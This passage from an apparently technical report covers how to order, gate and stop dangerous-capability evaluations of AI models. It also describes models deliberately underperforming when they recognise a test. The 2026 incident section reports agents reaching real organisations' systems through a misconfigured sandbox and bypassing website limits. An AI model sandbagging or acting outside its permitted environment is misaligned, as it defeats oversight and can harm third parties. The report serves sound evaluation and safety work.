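Recalculating the reservation values after each result doesn't solve the problem, because U still has the higher value at the start. When there are only a few methods, the planner can find the best plan exactly. Six methods with three possible results each have at most 4⁶ = 4,096 states, since each method either hasn't run or has given one of its three results.

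For larger problems, researchers have proved approximation guarantees for a version in which each box contains a price and the searcher minimises the total of the opening costs and the price finally paid. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantee, a factor of 9.22. Its method chooses an order by turning the problem into min-sum set cover, which loses a factor of up to 5.83. Deciding when to stop without knowing which scenario is true loses a further factor of up to 1.58.

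*Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) lowered the factor to 4.43 with a simpler method, which recalculates Weitzman's reservation values after each box using only the fact that the search hasn't stopped. For a second version, which uses the exact value found in each box, Gergatsouli and Tzamos can prove only a factor of 5.83. A moderate number of past cases is enough to keep the first version's guarantee close to 4.43, but no such result is possible for the second.

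Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025) reached a factor of 4 in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*. Their method solves an optimisation problem to decide how early it should tend to open each box, draws a random order from the solution, and stops when the search effort is large enough relative to the best price found. No efficient method can guarantee a lower factor unless P = NP, because min-sum set cover is a special case with the same limit.

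All three guarantees compare the method with the best plan that fixes its order in advance but may stop at any point. A fully adaptive plan could do much better, as in an extreme case described by Chawla and colleagues where the first few prices encode the location of the best box. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2021) shows that competing with fully adaptive plans is essentially as hard as identifying which of m equally likely scenarios is true. The approximation factor of known efficient methods grows roughly with log m, and whether a constant factor is possible is an open question.

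The guarantees also don't carry over to maximising net value, which is severity minus cost. To use them, the planner can instead minimise the cost of testing plus the severity that the tests miss. With 100 as the highest possible severity, the best plan for independent U and V has a total of 100 − 26 = 74. A factor of 4 would allow a total of 296, which is worse than the 100 from running no tests at all. Chawla and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee any constant fraction of the best net value unless P = NP, even when the comparison is with a plan that opens a fixed set of boxes. Net value is the difference between two quantities that may be almost equal, so a small relative error in either can reduce it to zero.

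### One capability or several domains

Counting only the most severe result makes sense when the tests are different ways of measuring one capability. Once evaluators have shown that a model can break into a well-protected network, a weaker demonstration of the same skill adds little. Counting only one result makes much less sense when the tests cover different domains. Suppose U is a cyber test and V is a biology test, their results are independent, and each finding leads to its own safeguards. The value is then the sum of the two findings, so running both tests nets (20 − 10) + (30 − 10) = 30. A planner who used the single-capability rule would skip V whenever U succeeded and net only 26.

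If results in different domains are independent and the domains share no budget or deadline, the planner can apply Weitzman's rule separately in each domain. Correlation between domains makes this harder. Chawla and colleagues study a minimising version of the problem in which the searcher must choose one option from each of k groups. Their method guarantees an approximation factor that grows with log k, and they prove that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can do substantially better.

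Even within one domain, findings other than the worst may be useful to a developer, such as a second route of attack that needs its own defence. In *A More General Pandora Rule?*, Olszewski and Weber study payoffs that depend on every finding. For a broad class of these payoffs, they prove that a version of Weitzman's rule can be optimal for all costs and probabilities only if the problem can be converted into Weitzman's original one.

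The conversion works when each finding has some value of its own and the most severe one adds an extra amount. The planner subtracts a test's expected own contribution from its cost, and its actual own contribution from the severity of its finding. For example, suppose U and V again test one capability independently, and a finding that isn't the worst counts for half its severity. V's own contribution then averages 15, so its adjusted cost is 10 − 15 = −5, and V is worth running even after U has found a severity of 100.

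## Test errors, screening tests and when to stop sampling

The calculations so far assume that every test result is correct. A real test can give a false negative, missing a capability the model has, or a false positive, flagging one it lacks. False negatives do more damage when evaluators use each result to decide what to run next.

Suppose two tests for the same capability each detect it in 90% of the models that have it, and their errors are independent. Evaluators who run both and treat a positive on either as a detection miss 1% of capable models. If they run the second test only when the first is positive, they miss 19%, because a capable model has to test positive twice (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Adding a third similar test to the chain would raise the misses to 27%. A false negative on the first test also means that no later test is run, whether that is one uplift trial or a dozen tests.

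The same gate may keep missing the capability in later models. In the formula from Bova and colleagues, if tests have a constant sensitivity r and each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, models get 1/r units past the threshold on average before a test detects this. Halving r from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the lag from 2 units to 4.

### A gate in front of the uplift trial

In the four-test suite, the human uplift trial (D) is the obvious test to put behind a gate, since it costs 60 units and the other three together cost 26. Suppose 30% of models have the capability that D measures, and D itself makes no errors. An invented screening test costs 4, flags 90% of the capable models and wrongly flags 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 models:

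| | Capable | Not capable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen flags the model | 270 | 210 | 480 |
| Screen doesn't flag the model | 30 | 490 | 520 |

The evaluators run D only on flagged models, so the expected cost falls from 60 to 4 + 0.48 × 60 = 32.8. They miss 30 capable models, or 3% of all models. These 30 are among the 520 unflagged models, so an unflagged model still has a 5.8% chance of being capable, and this is the figure its developer needs.

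The screen saves 27.2 units per model. At this setting, it is therefore better than running D on every model only if a miss costs less than 27.2 / 0.03 = 907 units, about the cost of fifteen uplift trials. Missing a model that can help someone build a biological weapon would probably cost far more. The planner can lower the score at which the screen flags a model, which catches more capable models but also sends more harmless ones to D. The strict and lenient settings below are also invented.

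| Setting | Capable models flagged | Others flagged | Expected cost | Missed, as a share of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 15% | 24.7 | 6% |
| Middle | 90% | 30% | 32.8 | 3% |
| Lenient | 98% | 60% | 46.8 | 0.6% |
| No screen | | | 60 | 0% |

Moving from the middle setting to the lenient one costs 585 units for each extra capable model found, and moving from the lenient setting to no screen costs 2,193. A planner who puts the harm of missing a capable model at 1,000 units should use the lenient setting, and one who puts it at 3,000 should not screen.

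With independent results, the best permitted order (A, B, C, D) reaches D 45.6% of the time. Adding the screen at its middle setting lowers the suite's expected cost from 47.70 to 35.30. The evaluators then clear a capable model by mistake in about 1.4% of cases, which is lower than the rate at which the screen alone would miss one, because some of those models trigger an earlier test. The screen and D act as one item that costs 32.8 and has a 27% chance of a trigger. Its cost divided by that chance is 121.5, still the highest ratio in the suite, so D stays last.

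Real error rates are hard to establish because cheap screens are usually proxies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of using a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen to judge whether an amateur could build a weapon with the model's help. A model could pass such a test and be useless in a laboratory, or do badly on it and still be a good guide. Barnett and Thiergart add that a precursor skill may be closer in difficulty to the dangerous capability than expected, in which case a screen would give little warning.

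Results from past models can't establish a screen's miss rate either, because few of those models were capable. If a screen has flagged all ten of the capable models it has been used on, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A planner who uses 10% in the calculation should also try 26%.

### Errors that several tests share

A second screen looks like a cheap remedy. If evaluators send a model to D when either screen flags it, and the errors are independent, the two screens together miss only 1% of capable models. But suppose 5% of capable models underperform on every test, and each screen still misses 10% overall. Each then misses 5.26% of the remaining 95%, and the share that both miss is

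0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 × 0.0526 = 0.053

or 5.3%. A tenth screen would not bring this below 5%. If those models underperform on D too, removing the gate won't find them either.

The shared errors also make negative results less reassuring. After one negative screen, the chance that the model is capable is 5.8%. If a second screen is also negative, that chance falls to 0.9% with independent errors but only to 4.4% with shared ones (assuming that wrong flags are independent in both cases). Evaluators who clear models below 2% would clear this one by mistake if they assumed the errors were independent. Shared errors also raise the cost of each extra capable model that the second screen finds, from about 464 units to 827.

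Weak elicitation is a common cause of shared errors. If evaluators use the same poor tools or the same small token budget throughout a suite, a capable model may fail every test for the same reason. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists proper elicitation, suitable baselines and an account of statistical uncertainty among the conditions for a valid capability finding.

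A model might also recognise a test for a dangerous skill such as hacking and deliberately do badly, so that its developer chooses inadequate security (Barnett and Thiergart). Extra training on the task might reveal the model's real ability, but only where people can supply good examples, which rules out skills beyond human level and kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses information theory to show that if a model detects testing and adopts a single strategy for all its answers, no number of tests can provide more evidence than that strategy reveals.

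A second screen is therefore most useful when it would fail for different reasons from the first. It could use a much larger token budget, a different team, or a version of the model without safety training. Evaluators can also check the gate by running D on a random tenth of the models that the screen didn't flag, which adds 3.1 units per model. This check misses any errors that D shares with the screen.

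### Ordering tests that make errors

When positive results can be wrong, the ratio rule should treat a result as decisive only if the developer would act on it without confirmation. The screen costs 4 and flags 48% of models, so counting a flag as a trigger would give it a ratio of 8.3, by far the lowest in the suite. The screen would then run first and end testing for nearly half of all models, and 44% of the flagged models would not have the capability.

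False positives also accumulate under an OR rule. If each of twenty independent tests wrongly triggers for 5% of harmless models, 64% of harmless models will trigger at least one. Reordering the tests doesn't change this, because a harmless model must pass all twenty to be cleared. To reduce false positives, the planner has to make each test harder to trigger or require a second positive result.

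Ünlüyurt describes how researchers have included such errors in the ordering problem. The planner can add a cost for each wrong decision, as in the 907-unit calculation above. The planner can also find the cheapest plan that keeps the probability of a wrong decision within a set limit, or fix the budget and maximise the probability of being right. With a limit on errors, the evaluators stop when they are confident enough or when no tests remain.

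One study that Ünlüyurt reviews covers "at least k of n tests trigger" rules when tests can give both false positives and false negatives. Under some technical assumptions, it converts the problem into one with perfect tests and solves it exactly and quickly. Another study, which also includes prerequisites, searches for good plans by trial and error and uses simulation to estimate how well each would do, without a guarantee of finding the best.

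A few studies also let the planner repeat a test once. For AI models, a repeat helps account for random variation between runs, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. It does not correct for a poor prompt or a missing tool, because the second attempt has the same fault.

### Stopping within one test

Most AI tests already consist of many repeated trials, so evaluators also have to decide how many to run. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents optstop, a free tool from AISI that ends sampling early when the data are good enough. It keeps track of a credible interval, the range that should contain the model's true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default), and has two stopping rules:

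1. Precision: stop when the interval is narrower than a target that the evaluator has chosen.
2. Stabilisation: stop when the interval has more or less ceased to narrow, so that further trials would add little.

The tool applies these rules to the repetitions of a single task and to a whole group of tasks. If neither rule is met, the test runs to its planned length.

A string of failures makes the interval narrow quickly around zero, so the precision rule could stop sampling just before a rare success that would have changed the conclusion. For models with an estimated success rate below 1%, Optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, which in effect lowers a target of 5 percentage points to 1. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

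Pilditch tried Optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten repetitions. The pass/fail tests were MATH, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, public benchmarks of mathematics, difficult science and general knowledge. The tests with graded scores came from WritingBench, a public writing benchmark. Optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials, and stopping early changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the pass/fail tests, which are closest to most dangerous-capability tests, the savings were 59% to 84%. Pilditch expects smaller savings from leaner designs, including many expensive agent tasks.

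None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous capability. The guard also never activated, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested the guard on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without it, sampling stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, sampling continued for 910 trials and gave 0.8%. But this experiment switched the guard on at success rates below 10%, while the released tool's default is 1%. At that default, an early overestimate of 2.7% might have kept the guard from activating in time.

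Evaluators should also be careful about which tasks they group together. The fastest of the nine runs stopped after 54 trials, so at least 146 of its 200 tasks never ran. That hardly matters for an average score, but in a cyber test the model might never attempt the one task it could solve. Evaluators can put the hardest tasks in a separate group with a stricter target. The intervals are also somewhat overconfident. In a simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time.

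A decision doesn't always require a precise estimate. Suppose a trigger is a score above 80%. A wide interval from 30% to 50% is enough to decide, while a narrow one from 78% to 82% is not, because it includes scores on both sides of the trigger. If the exact score has no other use, evaluators can stop sampling as soon as the whole interval lies on one side of the trigger, but if they check repeatedly, they need a method of calculating the interval that accounts for the repeated checks.

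AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for its testing software Inspect, describes an interface for rules of either kind. AISI suggests trying optstop first on a finished evaluation, then alongside a full run, and only then letting it stop a live evaluation. The tasks have to run in random order because the early ones may otherwise be easier than the rest.

### How many failures support a claim of absence

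A developer that wants to report that a model can't do something has to state what success rate it is ruling out. If the true success rate is p, the probability of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p at 95% confidence, the developer has to run enough trials to make this probability 5% or less.

| Success rate to rule out | Trials needed, all failures | Cost at $10 a trial |
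|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $290 |
| 5% | 59 | $590 |
| 1% | 299 | $2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $29,950 |

The number of trials is roughly 3/p. The $10 price is the average for the cyber runs in the study by AISI and Irregular.

The success rate that matters depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If failed attempts take little time or money and nobody notices them, showing that the success rate is below 5% provides little reassurance.

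Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, set out a formal statistical test for claims that a capability is absent and apply it to published evaluations. They report that several widely cited negative findings have too little data to support the policy claims based on them. They also correct for testing several capabilities at once. To rule out a 1% success rate for four capabilities, with 95% confidence in all four claims together, the simplest correction requires 437 straight failures per capability, compared with 299 without it.

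The trials have to be independent, and repeated attempts at one task are not. If the model either can or can't do each task, ten failed attempts at each of six tasks provide only six observations, and the model might be able to do as many as 39% of such tasks. Counting all 60 failures as independent would seem to rule out a success rate of 5%. The same issue arises in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which counts false alarms in its own evaluation method. It found none in 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under different conditions gives none in 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper bases its safety claim on the 20. It adds that the limit doesn't cover kinds of component that it left out.

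A clean result is also weaker evidence when the event is rare. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers at a given rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. Finding no harmful answers divides the odds of the higher rate by almost 14 if that rate is 1%, but by only 1.3 if it is 0.1%. With at most 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%.

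Improving elicitation is much more efficient than enlarging the benchmark. Kaur calculates that if a procedure gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single clean result provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 prompts at the 0.1% rate. A high success rate against dangerous models isn't enough by itself, because a clean result would provide no evidence if the procedure succeeded just as often against safe models.

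Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each trial and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It can't shorten a run with no successes, because any rule that clears a model after fewer than 299 straight failures would clear a model with a 1% success rate more than 5% of the time. The savings must come from larger test plans that allow an occasional success.

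Evaluators can't get the same savings by changing the plan during testing. A plan that tolerates one success needs 473 trials to rule out a 1% rate. Suppose evaluators plan to stop after 299 trials, see one success, and decide to continue to 473. This gives the model two chances to pass, which raises the probability of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% success rate from 5% to 7.6%.

### Letting earlier results choose the next test

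Skilled auditors often choose cases similar to those that have already gone wrong, and stop when they have seen enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that keeps the error rate correct however the auditor chooses the next case and whenever the auditor stops. An ordinary significance test does not, because someone who keeps checking it will eventually get a "significant" result even if nothing is wrong.

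The method works like betting against a claim. Zhou and colleagues study systems that do badly on some group of inputs, but the same bet works if the bad outcome is success at a dangerous task. Take the claim that a model succeeds at most 5% of the time on every kind of task in the suite. The evaluators start with a stake of 1. Before each trial they choose a kind of task, draw a task of that kind at random, and bet that the success rate is really 30%. Each result multiplies the stake by the ratio of the two probabilities:

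after a success: 0.30 / 0.05 = 6

after a failure: 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.74

If the claim is true, no bet makes money on average (at exactly 5%, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.74 ≈ 1). By a standard theorem, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. Evaluators who reject the claim when the stake reaches 20 therefore have at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim, even if they chose each task based on all the earlier results. Two successes in the first three trials bring the stake to 26.5, which is enough to reject the claim.

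Ten failures in a row at the start reduce the stake to 0.05, and even three successes straight afterwards would not raise it to 20. The most powerful version in the paper allows for a slow start by dividing the stake among many possible starting points and adjusting the assumed success rate as results come in.

Clearing a model takes longer. Zhou and colleagues test a second claim, that the auditor's strategy will find a problem within a budget of m observations. They prove that before observation m, no valid method can reject this claim with a probability above the method's error rate. Evaluators can therefore stop early if they find a problem, but they have to use the whole budget before they can pass a model, much as a harmless model has to go through every test under an OR rule. They also need some further trials to pass it, because the betting against the second claim starts only at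 observation m.

Whether a system passes also depends as much on the auditor as on the system. In simulations with science questions, Zhou and colleagues gave a system an artificial weakness in chemistry. Audits that followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed it, while adaptive audits found the weakness much more often. An auditor who already knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 observations. In a second experiment, on software that extracts social information from clinical notes, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with the lowest accuracy. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weakness, and only in the limit of a very large budget.

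Both experiments used automated auditors and ordinary errors, so the method is untested with human experts probing a model for dangerous skills. The guarantee applies only to groups that make up at least a chosen share of all inputs, which was 5% in the experiments. An audit with that setting could miss a dangerous capability that appears on 1% of tasks and still be statistically valid.

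## Deadlines, parallel teams and events that halt testing

The plans so far assume one test at a time and no deadline. In practice, access to a model may end on a fixed date, and several teams may be able to test at once. Agnetis and colleagues call this the time-critical testing problem. Each test takes one period, each team can run one test per period, and the teams must have enough periods before the deadline to run every test. All the teams stop as soon as a result settles the decision.

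A plan now divides the tests into groups, one for each period. Under an OR rule with independent results,

expected cost = cost of group 1 + P(no trigger in group 1) × cost of group 2 + …

and so on for later groups. A trigger saves the cost of later groups but not of the other tests in its own group, which have already started.

### Two teams and two periods

Suppose two teams have two periods for the four-test suite, and the short cyber test (A) doesn't have to come before the cyber range (B). The best plan is to run B and the research tasks (C) first, then A and the uplift trial (D):

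(10 + 12) + 0.60 × 0.80 × (4 + 60) = 52.72

If A has to come before B, A must run in the first period and B in the second, so the planner can only choose whether C or D runs alongside A. The better plan is A and C, then B and D:

(4 + 12) + 0.95 × 0.80 × (10 + 60) = 69.20

Without a deadline, the same suite costs 47.70. Nearly all of the increase with the deadline comes from the uplift trial. The trial then starts at the same time as B, so a trigger on B comes too late to save the trial's cost, and the evaluators pay for it 76% of the time instead of 45.6%.

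| Periods | Best plan, no prerequisite | Cost | Best plan, A before B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B and C; A and D | 52.72 | A and C; B and D | 69.20 |
| 3 | B; A and C; D | 46.96 | A and C; B; D | 50.96 |
| 4 | B; C; A; D | 46.48 | A; B; C; D | 47.70 |

A tight deadline can greatly increase the cost of a prerequisite. Requiring A before B adds 1.22 units with four periods, 4.00 with three and 16.48 with two. A third period would save these evaluators 18.24 units and a fourth only 3.26 more, so they have good reason to negotiate hard for the third.

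### When to run tests in parallel

Agnetis and colleagues prove that running tests at the same time lowers the expected cost only if the deadline leaves too few periods to run them one at a time. If evaluators move one test out of a simultaneous group and into its own period straight afterwards, they can skip it whenever the rest of the group gives a trigger, and nothing else becomes more expensive. Planners should therefore use every available period, even if this leaves some teams idle.

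Once the planner has formed the groups, the ratio rule still makes them easy to order. It divides each group's total cost by its probability of at least one trigger. Choosing the groups is harder, and the problem is NP-hard even with two periods.

A natural shortcut is to pick the group with the lowest ratio for each period, as long as the remaining tests still fit before the deadline. In the four-test suite without the prerequisite, this puts A and B first, at an expected cost of 55.04 instead of 52.72. The loss can be far larger. Agnetis and colleagues give an example with three tests, two teams and two periods, here with one possible set of numbers:

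| Test | Cost | Trigger probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.01 |

The shortcut starts with test 2 alone, because it is free. Tests 1 and 3 then have to run together, so the expected cost is 0.99 × 101 = 99.99. Starting with test 1 alone has an expected cost of 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2. With more extreme numbers, the shortcut can be worse by any factor.

A better method starts from any grouping and repeatedly tries a change: it swaps tests between groups or moves one into a free place, sorts the groups again, and keeps the change if it lowers the cost. In the four-test suite, swapping A and C turns the shortcut's plan into the best one. This method can also get stuck on a poor plan, but in Agnetis and colleagues' experiments it came close to the best plan.

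Exact answers are harder to get with general optimisation software. With a half-hour limit, Agnetis and colleagues' best formulation solved all 30 random cases with four teams and four periods, but only one of 30 with two teams and eight periods, although both have 16 tests. The recursion over sets of completed tests is more practical at this size. The planner adds a group of tests at each step instead of a single test, which takes about a million comparisons for the two-team case. Scheduling 20 tests for four teams over five periods takes about 80 million, which is still manageable.

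The grouping matters less when most models are harmless. If q is the probability that the whole suite produces no trigger, any plan costs at most 1/q times as much as the best one. When q is 90%, that is at most 11% more.

### Tests of different lengths

Real tests rarely all take one period. Suppose two teams have access to the model for 20 days, and the tests have the durations used earlier (1 day for A, 5 for B, 6 for C and 15 for D). The uplift trial (D) has to start by the end of day 5. If A comes before B, B's result arrives at the end of day 6, one day after that deadline.

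How much this matters depends on whether the evaluators can cancel the trial. If its cost of 60 units builds up at 4 a day, a trigger on B wastes only one day's cost. The evaluators can run C alongside the trial after B, for an expected cost of 52.41. If they have to pay all 60 units when the trial starts, the same plan has an expected cost of 77.34. A planner who needs to start an expensive trial early should agree in advance what the evaluators owe if they stop it.

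### Fixed set-up costs and batches

Parallel testing can also save money without a deadline if each round of testing has a fixed cost, such as reserving a secure computing cluster. Ünlüyurt describes this variant as batch testing: evaluators can run any number of tests together, and each batch costs a fixed amount plus the cost of its tests. For the four-test suite without the prerequisite, the best grouping depends on the fixed cost:

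| Fixed cost per batch | Best batches, in order |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | B; C; A; D |
| 1 to 10 | B; A and C; D |
| 10 to 26.7 | B and C; A and D |
| 26.7 to 71.6 | A, B and C; D |
| Above 71.6 | All four together |

The uplift trial is in the last batch in every case, and it shares that batch with B only when the fixed cost is higher than the trial's cost.

Agnetis and colleagues note that the fixed cost can also represent a penalty for each period the decision remains open. A developer that loses 15 units for every period of delay should therefore run B and C together, then A and D, even if there is no deadline. For larger suites, they cite a method that guarantees a cost of at most about 6.83 times the minimum, and a later one that can get as close to the minimum as the planner wants, with more computation.

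### Tests that may end the testing

Unlike a deadline, a halt is not known in advance. For example, a developer might suspend all testing after an agent gets out of its test environment. Suppose each test has a value v, which is how useful its result would be, and a survival probability s, which is the probability that it finishes without causing a halt. Assume that a test that causes a halt yields nothing and that no later test can run. The aim is now to collect as much value as possible before a halt.

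The best order again follows from swapping two neighbours, i and j, which testing reaches with probability R. The pair's expected value is

i first: R × [sᵢvᵢ + sᵢsⱼvⱼ]

j first: R × [sⱼvⱼ + sᵢsⱼvᵢ]

Tests before and after the pair are unaffected. Test i should go first when the first line is larger, which happens exactly when sᵢvᵢ/(1 − sᵢ) is larger than sⱼvⱼ/(1 − sⱼ). The best order is therefore

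highest s × v / (1 − s) first

This ratio is the total value that evaluators would collect on average if they could repeat the test until it caused a halt.

| Test | Value | Survival probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | 10 | 0.99 | 990 |
| Uplift trial | 40 | 0.95 | 760 |
| Internet-connected agent test | 50 | 0.80 | 200 |

In this invented example, the best order starts with the least valuable test, and its expected value is

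0.99 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.95 × 40 + 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 50 = 85.14

The reverse order, which puts the most valuable test first, yields 77.92, the lowest of all six orders. The chance that some test causes a halt is about 25% in every order. The order changes only how many results the evaluators have when testing halts.

In *Quiz Show Games*, Yao, Lidbetter and Baykal-Gürsoy (2026) trace the rule to Kadane (1969), who studied a quiz show in which a contestant wins a prize for each correct answer and leaves after the first wrong one. *Search and Rescue in the Face of Uncertain Threats* (2019) gives the same rule for a machine that may break down during a job, and credits it to a 2009 study by Agnetis and others.

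Kadane's version also allows a consolation prize for a wrong answer. In a test suite, this prize is the value of what evaluators learn from a test that causes a halt, and the planner adds it to the ratio. Yao and colleagues give the example of a country that expels nuclear inspectors once they find a breach, so the most valuable finding is the one that ends the inspections. In the invented suite, however, a halt in the agent test would have to be worth more than 560, over five times the value of all three results together, before the test moved ahead of the uplift trial.

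Testing may also halt for reasons unrelated to the test in progress. Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that evaluators lose access to the model, and the question set, agent test and uplift trial take 1, 5 and 15 days. This additional risk lowers the survival probability to 0.72 for the agent test and 0.70 for the trial. Their ratios become about 131 and 94, so the agent test should now run before the trial.

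### Leaving out a test or isolating it

When testing costs nothing, adding a test at the end of the order can't reduce the expected value. If each test has a preparation cost, the planner also has to decide which tests to include, the problem studied in *The Unreliable Job Selection and Sequencing Problem* (2025). The uplift trial contributes 37.62 to the total of 85.14, but it is worth preparing only if its preparation costs less than 35.64. The difference of 1.98 is the value the evaluators would lose on average because a halt in the trial would prevent the agent test.

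Running tests in several isolated environments can limit the loss from a halt, if a halt in one environment doesn't stop the others. Putting the agent test in its own environment and the other two tests in another raises the expected value from 85.14 to 87.52. *The Largest-Z-ratio-First algorithm is 0.8531-approximate for scheduling unreliable jobs* (2019) proves that a simple method based on the same ratio always achieves at least 85.31% of the best possible expected value, however many environments there are.

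### When a decisive result and a halt are both likely

The ratio rule puts a test early if it is likely to settle the decision, while the halt rule puts a test late if it is likely to end the testing. The two rules can conflict on a difficult cyber test, because a model that can break into a simulated network is also more likely to escape from it.

The planner can weigh the two risks by putting a price on a halt. Let p be the probability of a trigger, h the probability of a halt, and L the loss if testing ends with the decision still open. A test then has an expected cost of c + hL and ends the testing with probability p + h, so the usual swapping proof gives

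lowest (c + h × L) / (p + h) first

Suppose B has a 5% chance of causing a halt, the other tests have none, and A doesn't have to come before B. B still goes first if L is below 340 units, about four times the cost of the whole suite. B moves behind C when L exceeds 340, behind A when L exceeds 520, and behind the uplift trial when L exceeds 1,600. The formula assumes the loss is the same no matter when the halt occurs.

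If L is below c/p, which is 25 for B, a chance of a halt moves the test *earlier* in the order, because a halt saves the cost of the remaining tests. A planner who sees this should check whether leaving the decision open really does so little harm.

The policy should also say in advance whether an escape from the test environment counts as a trigger. If it does, an escape settles the decision and should be included in p. The escape may still cause a suspension that prevents tests of other models.

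### Evaluations that developers suspended in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both suspended evaluations in 2026 after agents acted outside their test environments.

| Developer | What stopped | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations by outside partners | 23 July | By 31 August |
| Anthropic | Its own cyber evaluations | 23 July | By 31 August, after a shorter pause |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October for training and internal use |
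| Anthropic | Live internet access in all internal evaluations | October | No date set |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the first suspension began the day Anthropic started reviewing its old transcripts. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which a model had gained access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic later identified a fourth incident in an evaluation built by the same partner.

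Anthropic says it suspended all cyber evaluations, while Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) mentions only those that could access the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused internal evaluations briefly and that both internal and external evaluations were running again by 31 August. The external pause therefore lasted at most 39 days, and Reuters reports that it lasted "several weeks".

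OpenAI's suspension was shorter but covered more. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, the company halted training and evaluation after a research model used a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which quotes OpenAI as saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. The quotation doesn't mention evaluations, which may have resumed on another date. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause ending on 1 October must have begun around 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training.

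In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations after finding that its models had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, from UA.News, reports that the restriction will last until the company is confident it can control and track its agents. Anthropic planned to move some evaluations offline and discontinue others, so the halt may be permanent for some tests.

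Anthropic also announced a six-week delay to its new models, planned to last until January. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay wasn't connected to any incident. The delay applied to development, not evaluation.

These cases only partly fit the halt rule, which assumes that a halt comes immediately and stops all testing. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it did not suspend its cyber evaluations until July. The suspension interrupted whatever cyber tests were running by then, so putting the risky test last would not have protected them. It did not affect biology tests, whereas OpenAI's suspension covered far more than cyber tests. A planner should therefore note which other tests each possible halt would stop. Outside evaluators often have less than three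 weeks with a model, so a suspension of several weeks may end their testing altogether.

The cases also help little in estimating survival probabilities. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but four of the six came from the same evaluation, and all six depended on a misconfigured connection. The chance of a halt depends much more on whether someone has checked the environment than on the number of runs.

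Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model look for weaknesses in it under close supervision. It also asks them to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. Finally, it asks for monitoring that ends a run when the model goes outside its permitted scope. If the monitor acts in time, the team loses one run and avoids a possible halt of the whole suite.

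If such measures raised the agent test's survival probability in the invented suite from 0.80 to 0.95, its ratio would rise from 200 to 950, moving it ahead of the uplift trial. The suite's expected value would rise by 7.52, from 85.14 to 92.66. That gain is slightly larger than the difference in expected value between the best and worst orders before the change.

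## Running an ordered suite in an audit

A developer testing its own model can order the tests to answer its question at the lowest cost. An outside auditor can use the same methods, but the developer supplies many of the inputs, and some results would force the developer to delay a release or pay for stricter safeguards. The auditor therefore has to consider who gains from a proposed order as well as what it costs.

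### What the auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as an independent check of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. Outside evaluators often get much less access. According to Charnock and colleagues, many have only black-box access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers but nothing more. If they have to use the commercial version, its safety filters can hide what the model can do, and request limits may leave too few trials for a reliable estimate.

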